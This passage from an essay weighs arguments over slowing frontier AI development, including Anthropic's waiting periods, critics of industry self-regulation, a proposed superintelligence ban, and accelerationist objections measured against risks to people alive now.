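- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. If dangerous AI were six model generations away, a figure he calls optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and 90-day waits to about a year and a half. The 90-day waits would be worthwhile for living people if they lowered a 20%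 risk by about 0.9 percentage points, even if they delayed every benefit of AI by the full year and a half.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the word "cosmic" only to reject the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Every argument for delay needs this premise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, especially when he says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Safeguards that work on today's models may fail on superhuman ones.

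Politicians who want more than a slowdown also appeal mainly to the danger to people alive now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and set up a cabinet-level agency. Sanders defended such measures by citing Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Other supporters of a pause warned of attacks on infrastructure, bioterrorism and loss of control. Extinction is one of their reasons, but a 10% chance of killing everyone alive means 820 million expected deaths even without counting future people.

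None of these stated grounds relies on cosmic stakes. Some supporters may privately care a great deal about the far future, but they are asking for laws on grounds that citizens with ordinary moral views can share, as Shulman and Thornley recommend.

Critics still question who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. From the opposite side, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the regulators (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He adds that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect the companies already ahead.

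Amodei's proposals partly answer the first complaint, since outside evaluators and public authorities would check the companies, but they do less to answer the second. A law could reduce the danger by letting courts review the regulator's decisions and by making its powers expire unless the legislature renews them, although neither safeguard would help much if a few large companies wrote the rules.

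### What opponents of a slowdown answer

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives the shortest reply in a manifesto that the *Prospect* essay quotes: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." This claim is about people who are ill now or soon will be, so it doesn't depend on settling other galaxies either. It is too strong if taken literally, because a slowdown that prevented a disaster would save lives. But Andreessen is right that delay may have victims, and people who want a slowdown should count them.

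Opponents also say that a slowdown would let someone else win. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei himself argues against a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states might build AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies that China worries about existential risk too, and that it is too early to give up on an agreement.

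In the forum discussion of Bostrom's models, one reader who favours faster development objected to the impersonal argument. The reader said that if $10^{23}$ potential people each have significant moral weight, the billions of people now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, and called this "a ghastly moral stance". The reader also argued that a government that forces companies to delay a cure harms the patients who die waiting, just as someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient.

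Another reader answered that harming people is different from failing to help them. Nobody has a right to the discoveries a scientist might have made, and a patient can't sue an agency that turned down a research grant. The surgeon example is a fair challenge to this, because a cap would use force to stop work that other people were willing to do. But the law regularly stops people from giving patients promising but untested treatments, and the case for doing so is stronger when a mistake could kill people who never agreed to take part.

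The reader who favours speed admitted that their case depends largely on the risk being low. It also depends on how much haste adds to the risk. Under the table's assumptions, if the risk is 20%, launching superhuman AI a year sooner saves living people only if it raises the risk by less than about 0.6 percentage points.
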